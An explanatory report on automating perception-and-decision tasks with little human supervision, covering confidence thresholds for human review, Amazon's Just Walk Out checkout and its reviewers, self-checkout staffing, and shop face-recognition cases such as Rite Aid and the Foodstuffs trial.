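# Automating tasks that combine sensing and real-time decisions, with little or no human supervision, in retail, logistics and defence

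## What these tasks are and what it means to remove the supervisor

In a sensing-and-deciding task, a person or machine observes a changing physical scene and must act on it within a limited time. Cashiers, store detectives, warehouse pickers reaching into bins, truck drivers, and soldiers aiming at moving vehicles all do this kind of work. For most of the history of computing, only people could do it. Companies and armed forces now give parts of it to machines in shops, warehouses, freight, delivery and war, and many want those machines to run with few or no people watching.

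"Autonomous" is a loose term for systems that do these tasks without a supervisor. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reserve it for robots that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. This definition excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use, which follow a script or a remote operator. It still covers a wide range, from a warehouse arm that passes awkward items to a human worker to a munition that nobody can recall after launch.

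### From the sensor to the record

Suppose, for example, that a driverless truck is travelling at 105 kilometres an hour on a motorway, and a car is standing on the shoulder 120 metres ahead. The truck's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data about the scene. Recognition software identifies a stationary car in that data and, beside it, a shape that is probably a person. The software then predicts where the person will be in three seconds, which matters more than where the person is now. It chooses among a few options, such as holding the lane, braking or moving over, and sends commands to the brakes and steering. Finally, the computer stores the sensor data and a record of what the truck did, which engineers, insurers and courts will rely on heavily if something goes wrong.

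The truck covers about 29 metres a second, so it draws level with the car in roughly four seconds. The software has to run the whole cycle many times before then.

An error early in the chain carries through to every later step. If the recognition software labels the person as a road sign, the prediction will put the sign in the same place three seconds later, and the software will keep the truck in its lane with high confidence. The importance of each step also differs by sector. In a shop, prediction hardly matters, and the action is a charge that the shop can refund. A warehouse arm's success depends on its grip, and a weapon's action cannot be undone.

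Some recent robots carry out all the steps in one network. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study models that map camera images and a written instruction directly to motor commands, without separate stages for recognition, prediction and choice. The steps still describe what the robot has to do, but it is harder to find out which one failed.

Most pure reasoning tasks have no real-time deadline. When a model proves a theorem or drafts a contract, somebody can read the text, test it or discard it before it has any effect. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that language models solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level but cannot write the answer down with a pencil. For supervision, though, the time available for a check matters more than this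 gap in physical skill. Some purely symbolic work also leaves no time for a human check. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) notes that trading programs read company announcements and act on them faster than any human trader. Some sensing tasks, on the other hand, do leave time, as when a shop bills its customers an hour after they leave and can use that hour to check the bill.

### Why such work seemed out of reach

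The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had a billion years to refine how animals see and move. People do both so well that they mistake them for easy. Abstract thought is more recent, and he believed it was not intrinsically hard.

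Economists reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Many everyday tasks fail that test because nobody can state the rules. They took this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the skill of a driver as an example. They therefore classed steering a car through city traffic as nonroutine and saw limited opportunities for computers to replace truck drivers. They put "picking or sorting" among the routine manual tasks, where they expected substantial replacement. That was reasonable for identical parts on a line but too optimistic for a bin of mixed goods.

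A footnote in the same paper, which has held up better than the table, credits Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, with the remark that control of the environment can substitute for flexibility. When a machine can't cope with its surroundings, people can make the surroundings simpler. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot firm that Amazon bought in 2012, did this by sticking bar codes on the floor so that its robots could always determine their position.

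Frey and Osborne used Kiva's stickers as an example of sidestepping a perception problem. By 2013 they no longer thought automation was limited to tasks that could be written as explicit rules, since a program could learn patterns from enough data, and they expected forklifts and other cargo-handling vehicles to become driverless soon. They saw three remaining bottlenecks: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. Robots struggled to identify objects in clutter, to handle irregular shapes, and to notice and fix their own mistakes, such as dropping an item. Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to fully resolve these difficulties "in the next decade or two".

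Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that Moravec's observation should carry little weight as a forecast. He says that nobody has tested it, and that it looks true because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, made rapid progress on it.

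Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) attributes the change since then to deep learning, large language models, and the light electric motors that replaced heavy hydraulics in legged robots from 2016. Rivière and Denain found that robots now navigate commercially in several settings and pick simple items in warehouses, but that most other handling and assembly remains in the laboratory. So, in line with Simon's remark, Frey and Osborne's bottleneck has eased most where people could design the surroundings to suit the robot.

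### Where the people are

There are three levels of human control over a machine's decision. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and a person must approve it before the machine acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in the individual decision.

These positions apply to individual decisions rather than to whole systems. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods, handles most items without human approval but calls for a person in the rare case that it cannot manage one, according to Rivière and Denain. A person's actual position can also differ from the official one. A guard with a stop button who needs two seconds to understand an alert is out of the loop for any action that takes one second, because the action is over before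 the guard can stop it.

Autonomous weapons are the clearest case of taking the human out of the loop. Once activated, they select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where, according to the Turkish news channel Anews (2026). Terminal guidance is narrower because software only steers the weapon over the last stretch to its target without commands from an operator, often after a person has chosen the target.

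Even when nobody can intervene in an individual decision, people are still involved, some of them before the machine starts. They set its operating limits, which are the places, weather, speeds and situations in which it is approved to work alone. They may also have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A commander who restricts a weapon to one area and one type of target is also setting limits beforehand.

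Other people help during operation. A worker elsewhere may advise a vehicle that still controls its own driving (remote assistance) or take over its steering, braking or speed (remote driving). The supervision ratio is the number of machines that one person on duty watches or helps, and much of the saving in labour depends on it. When help does not come and the machine cannot continue safely, it needs a fallback, such as pulling over.

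Afterwards, reviewers check the record for missed events and false alarms, where the system reported a thief or a target that was not there. Both reviewers and live supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person or company also has to answer for any harm the machine does. Software cannot pay damages or stand trial, so this last role remains however well the machine works.

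### When the machine should act alone

Most operators have people check some of the system's decisions, but not all. They set a confidence threshold. The system acts alone when its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise stops or refers the decision to a person. A short calculation gives the right threshold.

Let p be the probability that the machine is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review, and assume that reviewers are always correct. Acting alone costs (1 − p)E on average. A review costs R whatever the answer turns out to be. The machine should therefore act alone when

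(1 − p)E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R/E.

Suppose a camera system in a shop has to determine whether a customer left with one carton of milk or two. A clerk who earns $30 an hour needs one minute to check the footage, so R is $0.50. A wrong bill costs the shop $10 in refunds and lost goodwill, so E is $10. The threshold is 1 − 0.50/10, or 95%. At 97% confidence, the expected loss from acting alone is $0.30, which is less than the $0.50 cost of calling the clerk. At 90% confidence, the expected loss rises to $1.00, so calling the clerk is worthwhile.

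Specialists know this as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of declining to answer to c, so c takes the place of R/E. With c = 0.2, the machine answers only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8. The system only has to determine whether the probability is above that threshold, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining vary from case to case. The cost of an error varies too, so billing for a bottle of whisky should have a stricter threshold than billing for a carton of milk.

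All of this assumes that the confidence figures match real accuracy, a property engineers call calibration. When the machine reports 95% confidence, it should be right about 95% of the time. If the shop's system reports 97% but is right only 90% of the time, it will repeatedly skip a $0.50 review and take on an expected loss of $1.00.

Robots do not meet this assumption reliably. Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models in simulation. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its chosen movements and compared this with how often the robot finished the task. The two did not match well, and the models were overconfident about some components of movement and underconfident about others. Averaging the confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction consistently reduced this mismatch. It is not yet clear whether these results hold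 for physical robots.

Developers train many of these models to imitate demonstrations, which teaches a robot what movement to make next but not how to tell whether the job is going well. *CalVLA* (2026) reports that, as a result, a robot can keep issuing confident actions after it has missed its grasp. The p in the rule has to be the probability that the outcome is right, and the probability that a demonstrator would have made the same movement is a poor substitute. *VLAConf* (2026) instead uses what the robot has seen so far to estimate the probability that the current attempt will succeed.

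*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports two answers, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. A confidence threshold suits ambiguous cases, but the confidence figure for a novel object may be worthless. A separate filter that compares the scene with the training data can then be the better safeguard.

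The reviewer is the other weak point. If reviewed cases still come out wrong with probability q, a review costs R + qE, and the threshold drops to 1 − q − R/E. With q at 2%, the shop's threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93. In the extreme case of automation bias, the reviewer approves whatever the machine proposes, so q equals 1 − p and the shop pays $0.50 for a review that removes no errors. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes "learning to defer" as a generalisation of the older approach. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost of declining with a handover to a human expert, so the quality of that expert has to be taken into account.

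A good reviewer must also be reachable in time. If each truck needs help twice an hour, for three minutes each time, one helper could serve ten trucks on average, with no slack. But a snowstorm can leave every truck on the same road needing help at once, and the tenth truck in the queue needs its answer long before the helper gets to it.

Where nobody can be reached, the machine must either act or stop, and the cost of stopping, S, replaces R. The machine should act when p exceeds 1 − S/E. A warehouse arm can leave an item in the bin at a cost of perhaps five cents, so if an error costs $10, it should act only when p is above 0.995. Stopping a truck is far more expensive because the load arrives late, a recovery crew may be needed, and a heavy vehicle standing beside fast traffic is dangerous. If stopping costs $500 and a crash costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.9995. The truck must also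 still be able to drive itself to a safe place before it can stop.

The same calculation applies to a weapon that has lost its radio link. If its designers count missing a target as half as bad as hitting the wrong one, the threshold is 0.5. If they count the two as equally bad, the threshold is zero, and by this calculation the weapon should strike however doubtful the target.

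## Shops without cashiers

A shop can refund a wrong charge, so it can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a driverless truck. Amazon has gone further than most retailers in automating checkout. Its Just Walk Out system, launched in 2018, uses cameras and sensors to calculate the bill, so customers can take goods off the shelves and leave without scanning anything or stopping at a till.

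### From the gate to the receipt

At most of these shops, customers tap a credit card at an entry gate. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* also lists phone wallets, app codes and staff badges, and some shops ask for payment at the exit instead. The system links the payment method to a temporary numeric code that identifies the shopper in the store and expires when they leave. According to Amazon (2023), the software uses no biometric information. It identifies which pixels belong to a person, where that person stands and where their hands are in relation to the shelves. If a shopper takes off a jacket, the software updates its description of them. Several people can enter on one card and get one receipt, and Amazon once handled a tour bus of 90 people this way.

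Ceiling cameras cover the whole floor. When a shopper picks up a product, the software must identify the shopper, the product and the quantity. It then adds the item to a virtual cart, and removes it if the shopper puts it back. Small items are hard to identify on camera, so shelves that hold chewing gum or lipstick may also have weight sensors. If such a shelf becomes 40 grams lighter while two people are reaching into it, the software can work out the likely product from the weight and who probably took it from the camera images. The system also uses a floor plan and catalogue pictures of the stock, as Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) explains.

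Most visits are easy for the system to handle, but it is sometimes unclear whether a shopper is taking something or leaving it. Chris Broaddus, an Amazon scientist, points out that a hand in a shelf may be picking up a product, returning it or just rummaging, and a large bag can block the camera's view of all three. Amazon gives the example of a shopper who picks up and puts down several kinds of yogurt while another customer reaches for the same one and the freezer door fogs up. Crowds make this harder because each extra shopper is another person a hand might belong to and another body in front of a camera. The software also can't assume that an item belongs on the shelf it was taken from, since a yogurt left among the sandwiches must still be charged as a yogurt when the next person takes it. Amazon says its system recognises the stray item and alerts an attendant to move it.

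Real footage contains few examples of some combinations of these events, so Amazon's researchers generated millions of artificial images and clips of shoppers to train the software. Until 2024, the software analysed each type of sensor data in turn. In July of that year, Amazon introduced a model that analyses them together, which GeekWire reports made the software better at handling cases such as two items being grabbed at once.

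The newest version doesn't use the weight sensors. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* describes a video model that handles ordinary events in a single fast pass. For hidden items, repeated picking and returning, or several small lookalikes, it switches to a slower mode, searching back through the footage, zooming in, following objects and counting. Amazon's engineers chose not to train a model to produce receipts directly from video. A receipt is a few words long, which is too little information for a model to learn how to interpret hours of footage from many cameras, so it could learn shortcuts that happen to produce the right bill. Amazon claims "near-human-level accuracy" for the new model and says it matches or beats the older system. It gives no error rate, so a retailer can't tell from this how many customers would get a wrong bill.

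Clothing is still difficult for cameras because it folds, stretches and gets tried on, so Amazon sells walk-through lanes that read a radio tag on each garment and show the total before the customer pays.

Customers get their receipt after they leave the shop. At the Amazon Fresh supermarkets, it could take anywhere from minutes to hours to arrive, according to *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024). The delay is inconvenient for anyone on a budget, but it also leaves time for a person to check the footage before the charge goes through.

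### How many receipts people checked

Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India in mid-2022 whose jobs included labelling images and videos to train the Just Walk Out model and double-checking some transactions, according to The Information's later summary of its May 2023 article *How Amazon’s Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled*. The figure from that reporting that caused most of the argument was about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of between 20 and 50. Those numbers are as given in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

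Few people noticed this until April 2024, when Amazon began removing Just Walk Out from its American supermarkets. A cruder version of the story then spread online, in which workers in India watched shoppers live and added up their purchases. Amazon (2024) denied this, saying that its staff label data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Jon Jenkins, who ran Just Walk Out, told Axios that the team in India watched some videos afterwards and checked receipts in "a small percentage of cases", and that the team had "way less than 1,000" people (*Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out*, 2024). Entrepreneur reported that a spokesperson, Nathan Strauss, referred to "a small minority" of visits.

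The fullest explanation came from Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. When the software's confidence in a visit falls below a threshold, somebody may verify the visit before the customer gets a receipt. Staff also check a small sample of other visits, since the system "can't audit itself", and they pay special attention to those that only just cleared the threshold. Visits above the threshold are charged automatically, and apart from the sampling, the only check on them is a customer who reads the receipt.

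Kumar rejected the figure of 700 as a share of receipts. He thought it probably combined different kinds of work, and said it "sounds high" even as a total for all the labelling. He said that in the early days of the large shops, Amazon labelled a significant portion of all visits to train its software, but not while it was producing receipts.

Amazon and The Information disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both say that people in India labelled footage and validated some purchases, and The Information never claimed that they watched live. They disagree about how many visits these workers checked and whether the check was needed for the bill. The Information's numbers come from its own reporting on Amazon's internal operation and cover only mid-2022. Amazon has said that the review rate fell after that, but its evidence is statements by executives and spokespeople, and Kumar declined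 to give the percentage when Del Rey asked for it. The length of a typical review and the number of wrong bills that reviewers catch are also unknown.

### The hours behind 1,000 sales

These unknowns determine whether the system saves any labour. Amazon has published no review times, but suppose a review takes 3 minutes and a cashier needs 2 minutes to serve a customer.

| Way of charging for 1,000 sales | Assumed time | Hours of work |
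|---|---|---|
| Cashier serves every customer | 2 minutes a sale | about 33 |
| People review 700 sales | 3 minutes a review | 35 |
| People review 50 sales | 3 minutes a review | 2.5 |
| People review 20 sales | 3 minutes a review | 1 |

At 700 reviews, the reviewers do slightly more work than the cashiers they replaced. At 50, they do less than a tenth as much. The break-even point is about 667 reviews, but it depends on how long each review takes. If reviewers need only 30 seconds, because the software takes them to the right moment in the footage, even 700 reviews take less than six hours.

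A reviewer in India probably earns far less than a cashier in Seattle, so a company may save money even if the total hours of work don't fall. If much of the 700 was labelling for training, as Kumar suggests, it was closer to an investment, and the need for it should shrink as the software improves. But if most of it was correcting bills, it's a running cost that grows with sales.

The size of the team doesn't show what share of visits people reviewed, either. Amazon's outside customers recorded 17.7 million shopping sessions in about a year to January 2026. Reviewing 700 of every 1,000, at 3 minutes each, would have taken about 620,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 340 full-time staff. At that volume, "way less than 1,000" people could therefore check a small minority of visits or most of them.

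### Why the supermarkets switched to carts

Amazon first put Just Walk Out into a full-size supermarket in Bellevue, Washington. The shop covered 25,000 square feet and, as *No Cashier?* reported at the time, also kept ordinary checkout lanes. The system eventually reached 47 Amazon Fresh supermarkets in the United States and Britain. In April 2024 Amazon announced that it would remove the system from all the American grocery shops that had it, 28 Fresh stores and two Whole Foods branches, though the British shops kept it.

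Amazon doesn't mention human review in its explanation. Kumar said that people on a large weekly shop want to see what they are spending and whether their coupons have worked, and Just Walk Out didn't show them this until the receipt arrived. Cost was another factor. A camera system gets more expensive with every square foot it covers, while the cost of smart carts depends on the number of shoppers. Fresh was also rearranging its shops and changing its range, and the software would have needed retraining each time. Some buildings needed extensive remodelling or had ceilings that were too low.

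The replacement, the Dash Cart, has a scanner, a scale, a screen and its own cameras. The customer signs in, scans or weighs each item, sees the running total, and leaves through a special lane without unpacking. The sensing problem is much smaller because the cart usually has one customer and only has to track what enters or leaves it, and the customer can see any mistake on the screen. But the customer now does part of the cashier's job. Amazon reported a 98% satisfaction rating and said that cart users spent 10% more than other Fresh shoppers. The higher spending may only show that people with big baskets choose the cart. In 2024 the carts accounted for 16% of Fresh sales, according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*.

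In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Fresh and Go shops, saying they lacked "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". Nawrocki (2026) put the number of shops at 72 in *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology*. Most closed by 1 February, but those in California stayed open longer to meet state requirements, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Parrish (2026) reported in *Former Amazon Fresh supermarket on Long Island to become Whole Foods* that by late August Amazon had assigned the store's lease to Whole Foods.

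Among the 72 closures, those of the small Go shops are better evidence about the cameras than those of the American Fresh shops. The Go shops were built around Just Walk Out and still didn't make enough money for Amazon to expand them. The Fresh shops had given up the system two years earlier, and the chain had struggled with profitability for years.

By contrast, Amazon's system has spread in other companies' shops, from about 140 locations in April 2024 to more than 360 in five countries by January 2026, by Amazon's count. Most are in stadiums, airports, hospitals and universities. Amazon has also installed the system in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported a new business customer in September 2026. The 17.7 million sessions at other companies' locations covered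 36.7 million items, or about two per visit. With so few items, shoppers don't need a running total, the software has few chances to make a mistake, and shoppers mainly want to avoid the queue.

Some of these shops run without staff at night. Amazon says shops that did this between 9 pm and 7 am sold 18% more on average. It also puts losses from theft below 1%, but only for shops that "complied with operational requirements".

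### One attendant for several tills

In ordinary self-checkout, the machine does much less. The customer identifies each item by scanning it, and one attendant watches several tills, approves alcohol sales and corrects errors. In many shops, a camera system above the till checks for items bagged without being scanned. If it flags one, the till pauses or calls the attendant, who decides whether it was theft, a mistake or a false alarm. Walmart said in 2019 that it was using such cameras in more than 1,000 shops. In 2020, a group of its employees complained that the software missed thefts and stopped innocent customers.

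Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, has done much of the research on what shops lose when customers scan their own goods. He and Matt Hopkins looked at about a million audited trips in which shoppers scanned goods as they went round the store. About $850,000 of some $21 million in goods, or 4%, had not been scanned. The figure includes both theft and honest mistakes, and scanning while shopping is closer to using a smart cart than a fixed till. In a 2022 survey by Beck, retailers attributed as much as 23% of their unexplained losses to self-checkout. This is the retailers' own estimate, and a large share of sales now goes through those tills anyway.

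More attendants should reduce the losses, but they also reduce the saving in labour. If each customer takes 3 minutes at a self-checkout till, six busy tills handle 120 sales an hour. One attendant for all six tills then uses about 8 hours of labour per 1,000 sales, a quarter of the 33 hours that cashiers need. Two attendants use about 17 hours. If the tills are busy only half the time, both attendant figures double.

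Since September 2025, an ordinance in Long Beach, California, has required large food shops and drugstores to provide one employee for every three self-checkout tills. It also limits customers at those tills to 15 items and bars them from buying goods there that are kept in locked cases. Supporters, including the grocery workers' union, argued that a lone attendant overseeing a long row of tills can neither prevent theft nor stay safe. A statewide bill with a similar aim had failed in the California legislature in 2024. Several Long Beach supermarkets, including branches of Vons and Albertsons, responded to the ordinance by closing their self-checkout lanes.

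## Face recognition against theft in shops

Some shops also use face recognition to look for particular people, usually those whom staff have accused of theft or violence. After a false match, staff may tell an innocent customer to leave in front of other shoppers, which a refund can't undo. Shops therefore normally have staff decide whether to approach or remove anyone the system flags.

### From a face to an alert

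Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes step by step how the system works in some of the group's New Zealand supermarkets. Each shop keeps its own watch list. After an incident, staff take a picture of the offender from the security footage, and two of them confirm that the picture is good and that the person meets the criteria, which include assault, threats, damage to property and theft of expensive goods. Someone who drives the getaway car can go on the list as an accomplice. Offenders stay on it for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

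The software turns each picture into a biometric template, which is a list of numbers. Modern systems do this with a neural network, trained to give similar numbers for two pictures of the same face, even if the light or the angle has changed, and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different faces. The software makes a template of every customer who comes in, compares it with each template on the watchlist and scores how similar they are. At Foodstuffs, a score of 93% or more triggers an alert. If no score is that high, the system deletes the picture and the template within 60 seconds.

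The alert goes to trained staff, and two of them must agree that the faces are "reasonably identical" before anyone acts on it.

### Nine thieves and ten strangers

The share of alerts that are right depends partly on how many people on the list come in, so a setting of 93% doesn't mean that 93% of alerts are right. Suppose 100,000 shoppers pass the cameras and 10 of them are on the list. If the system detects 90% of those 10 and wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the others, it produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so more than half of its alerts are wrong.

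If only one listed person visits, staff get at most one true alert but still about 10 false ones. If 10 listed people visit, and a stricter threshold reduces false matches to one in 100,000 and detection to 70%, staff get 7 true alerts and one false one, but the system misses three people instead of one. The threshold should be strict because a false accusation does far more harm than a wrong bill.

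A longer list also produces more false alerts, because the software compares every shopper with every entry. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a list of 100 people produces about one false match per 10,000 shoppers, as in the example. A list of 10,000 people produces about one per 100 shoppers, or roughly 1,000 false alerts over the same 100,000 visits.

### What a second look can repair

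Careful staff can remove many of these false alerts. If one employee recognises 80% of them as wrong, 2 of the 10 remain. If a second employee independently catches 80% of those, the shop wrongly approaches one person in 250,000. But the second employee will probably catch fewer, because both compare the same two pictures and the false matches that get past the first are likely to be the closest lookalikes. Each check also rejects some true matches. Neither check helps with the listed person whom the software missed, because there is no alert to review.

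Comparing faces also doesn't help if the wrong person is on the list. Jennie Sanders, a British shopper, had to leave a B&M shop after an alert from Facewatch, a company that supplies face recognition to many retailers. She had to send a copy of her passport to learn that the system had wrongly listed her for stealing a bottle of wine, according to Libertatea's *Cum au fost umiliți clienți nevinovați în magazinele din Marea Britanie*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian in May 2026. The software had matched her face correctly, so a second employee would only have confirmed the match.

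Staff can also confront the wrong person after a correct alert. On 6 August 2026 Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was at a self-checkout in the East Dulwich branch of Sainsbury's in London, waiting for someone to approve his alcohol. Two managers refused to serve him, citing an incident earlier that week. Sainsbury's and Facewatch say the software had correctly recognised somebody else and staff then confronted the wrong man. Arnold says he saw his own face ringed in red on a monitor as he left, which fits poorly with the companies' account unless the monitor rings every face it detects. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* adds that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, by which time the person who triggered one may have moved on. Employees at the Elephant and Castle branch had already made the same mistake with another customer, Warren Rajah.

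Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but not what happens after a shop worker receives the alert. It's unclear what the remaining 0.02% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of alerts, the 297,433 that Facewatch issued in the first half of 2026 would include about 60 wrong ones. If it is a percentage of all shoppers, 100,000 visits would produce 20 wrong alerts, twice as many as in the example above. Facewatch instead describes the 0.02% as a tolerance band that further checks filter out, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners After AI Wrongly Brands Customer*.

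### Two regulators, two outcomes

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid and Foodstuffs North Island used face recognition in the same basic way, but regulators judged them very differently. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rite Aid of failing to protect its customers from foreseeable harm (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. In June 2025 New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that Foodstuffs had complied with the Privacy Act during its trial of the technology. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the safeguards he relied on.

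| | Rite Aid, according to the FTC | Foodstuffs, according to the Privacy Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Tens of thousands of people, with alerts in shops across the country | A separate list for each shop |
| Who went on it | Security staff had instructions to "push for as many enrollments as possible" | People who had done serious harm, especially through violence, but no under-18s or people whom staff thought vulnerable |
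| Threshold | Rite Aid chose it with its suppliers, and staff generally did not see the scores | Foodstuffs raised it from 90% to 92.5% during the trial |
| Check before acting | The impression of shop employees with no training in comparing faces | Two trained employees |

Rite Aid's rules required evenly lit, front-facing pictures, but the FTC alleges that staff regularly added blurred or dark ones, partly because much of the crime took place at night, when the cameras worked least well. One bad picture could match many people. Employees in the Bronx added a picture in May 2020 that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another entry set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops in five days.

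Employees had little training or information to help them catch these errors. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company rarely checked that employees had received it, and the materials contained little or nothing about false matches. Most entries had no name, so employees could not check a match by asking customers who they were. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, but still logged thousands of false matches. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe someone or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

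Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Some customers had to leave without their medicine, and staff accused others of theft in front of their children or colleagues.

In the settlement, Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years and to set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Progressive Grocer describes the ban as covering surveillance purposes. Rite Aid told The Record that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began to investigate.

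### What the New Zealand trial measured

Webster had recommended that Foodstuffs run a trial, and his office commented on the safeguards and monitored the results. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 face scans and the system raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, or 69%, although every alert had a match score of at least 90%. The 534 alerts that staff did not confirm come to about one per 423,000 scans. The rate per visitor must be higher, because the total includes repeat scans of the same people.

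The number of innocent people whom staff approached is uncertain. Scarlatti, the analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, counted nine, two of whom staff asked to leave. It blamed all nine on human error, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. The full inquiry report, quoted in Mary Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, counts up to 13 failed checks, including cases in which staff approached someone before two employees had verified the match. Sagen also points to a further 104 cases in which the shops' notes don't show what happened. In 31 of these, staff clearly approached somebody but did not record whether the match was right.

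Sagen treats all 117 cases as potential failures. An unclear note leaves open whether there was a mistake. RNZ (2024) reported that about half of the alerts led staff to approach someone, which makes roughly 870 approaches. Nine mistakes would be 1% of those, and 117 would be 13%.

Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour, such as assault and verbal abuse, by 16% and prevented about 115 incidents. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching people and the rest to offenders staying away. The original plan was to compare these shops with others that had no face recognition, but according to Sagen's account of the inquiry report, the comparison shops stopped reporting regularly. The evaluators had to rely more on changes over time, without random assignment, so other changes in crime or security during those months could explain some of the 16%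 reduction.

Later data also suggest that the system reduces serious incidents, but they come from the same evaluator. Foodstuffs North Island reports that the system prevented an estimated 369 serious incidents from the start of the trial to July 2026, a reduction of 13%. The estimated fall in shoplifting was larger, at 23%, although the group justifies the system mainly as a way to protect staff and customers. Webster approved only the trial as Foodstuffs ran it, and he asked for improvements before any permanent use. The group has since raised the threshold to 93%.

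### Safer staff or wrongly accused customers

Retailers argue that a small number of people do much of the harm and that guards cannot remember all their faces. In the Foodstuffs shops with face recognition, repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded retail crime between 2023 and 2025. Foodstuffs also says that police do not attend thefts worth less than $1,000, which leaves staff to deal with people who may turn violent. In Britain, Sainsbury's cites figures from the British Retail Consortium, a trade body, that show around 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse against shop workers a day, up from 455 in 2019–20.

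Sainsbury's says theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its first two trial shops, and more than 90% of the offenders identified did not come back. These are the company's own figures, and some offenders may have gone elsewhere. Police-recorded shoplifting in England and Wales also fell by 4% in the year to March 2026, but that is far too little to explain a 46% drop. The chain had the system in more than 55 shops by July 2026 and planned to add about 150 before Christmas. After the Arnold case, it apologised and switched off the cameras at East Dulwich but did not change that schedule.

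Critics object that accused customers have to prove their innocence, often without knowing what they are accused of. Sanders, Rajah and a third British shopper, Ian Clayton, all complained, and Libertatea reports that none had received a reply after seven months. Facewatch shares reports between retailers, so a wrong entry can affect someone in other shops too. Foodstuffs limits this harm by keeping each list within one shop. A shopper whom staff wrongly accused during the New Zealand trial told RNZ that nine compromised customers for 100 prevented incidents was a high rate of harm, the NZ Herald reported. Scarlatti's director judged that the benefits outweigh the risks, but his firm also thought face recognition most likely increases the chance of staff approaching the wrong person, because they approach more people overall.

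Australia's privacy regulator has been stricter than New Zealand's. In November 2024 it found that the hardware chain Bunnings had breached privacy law with its face recognition system, as JURIST's *Australia hardware chain breached privacy with facial recognition* (2024) reported. Bunnings had the right to seek a review of the decision.

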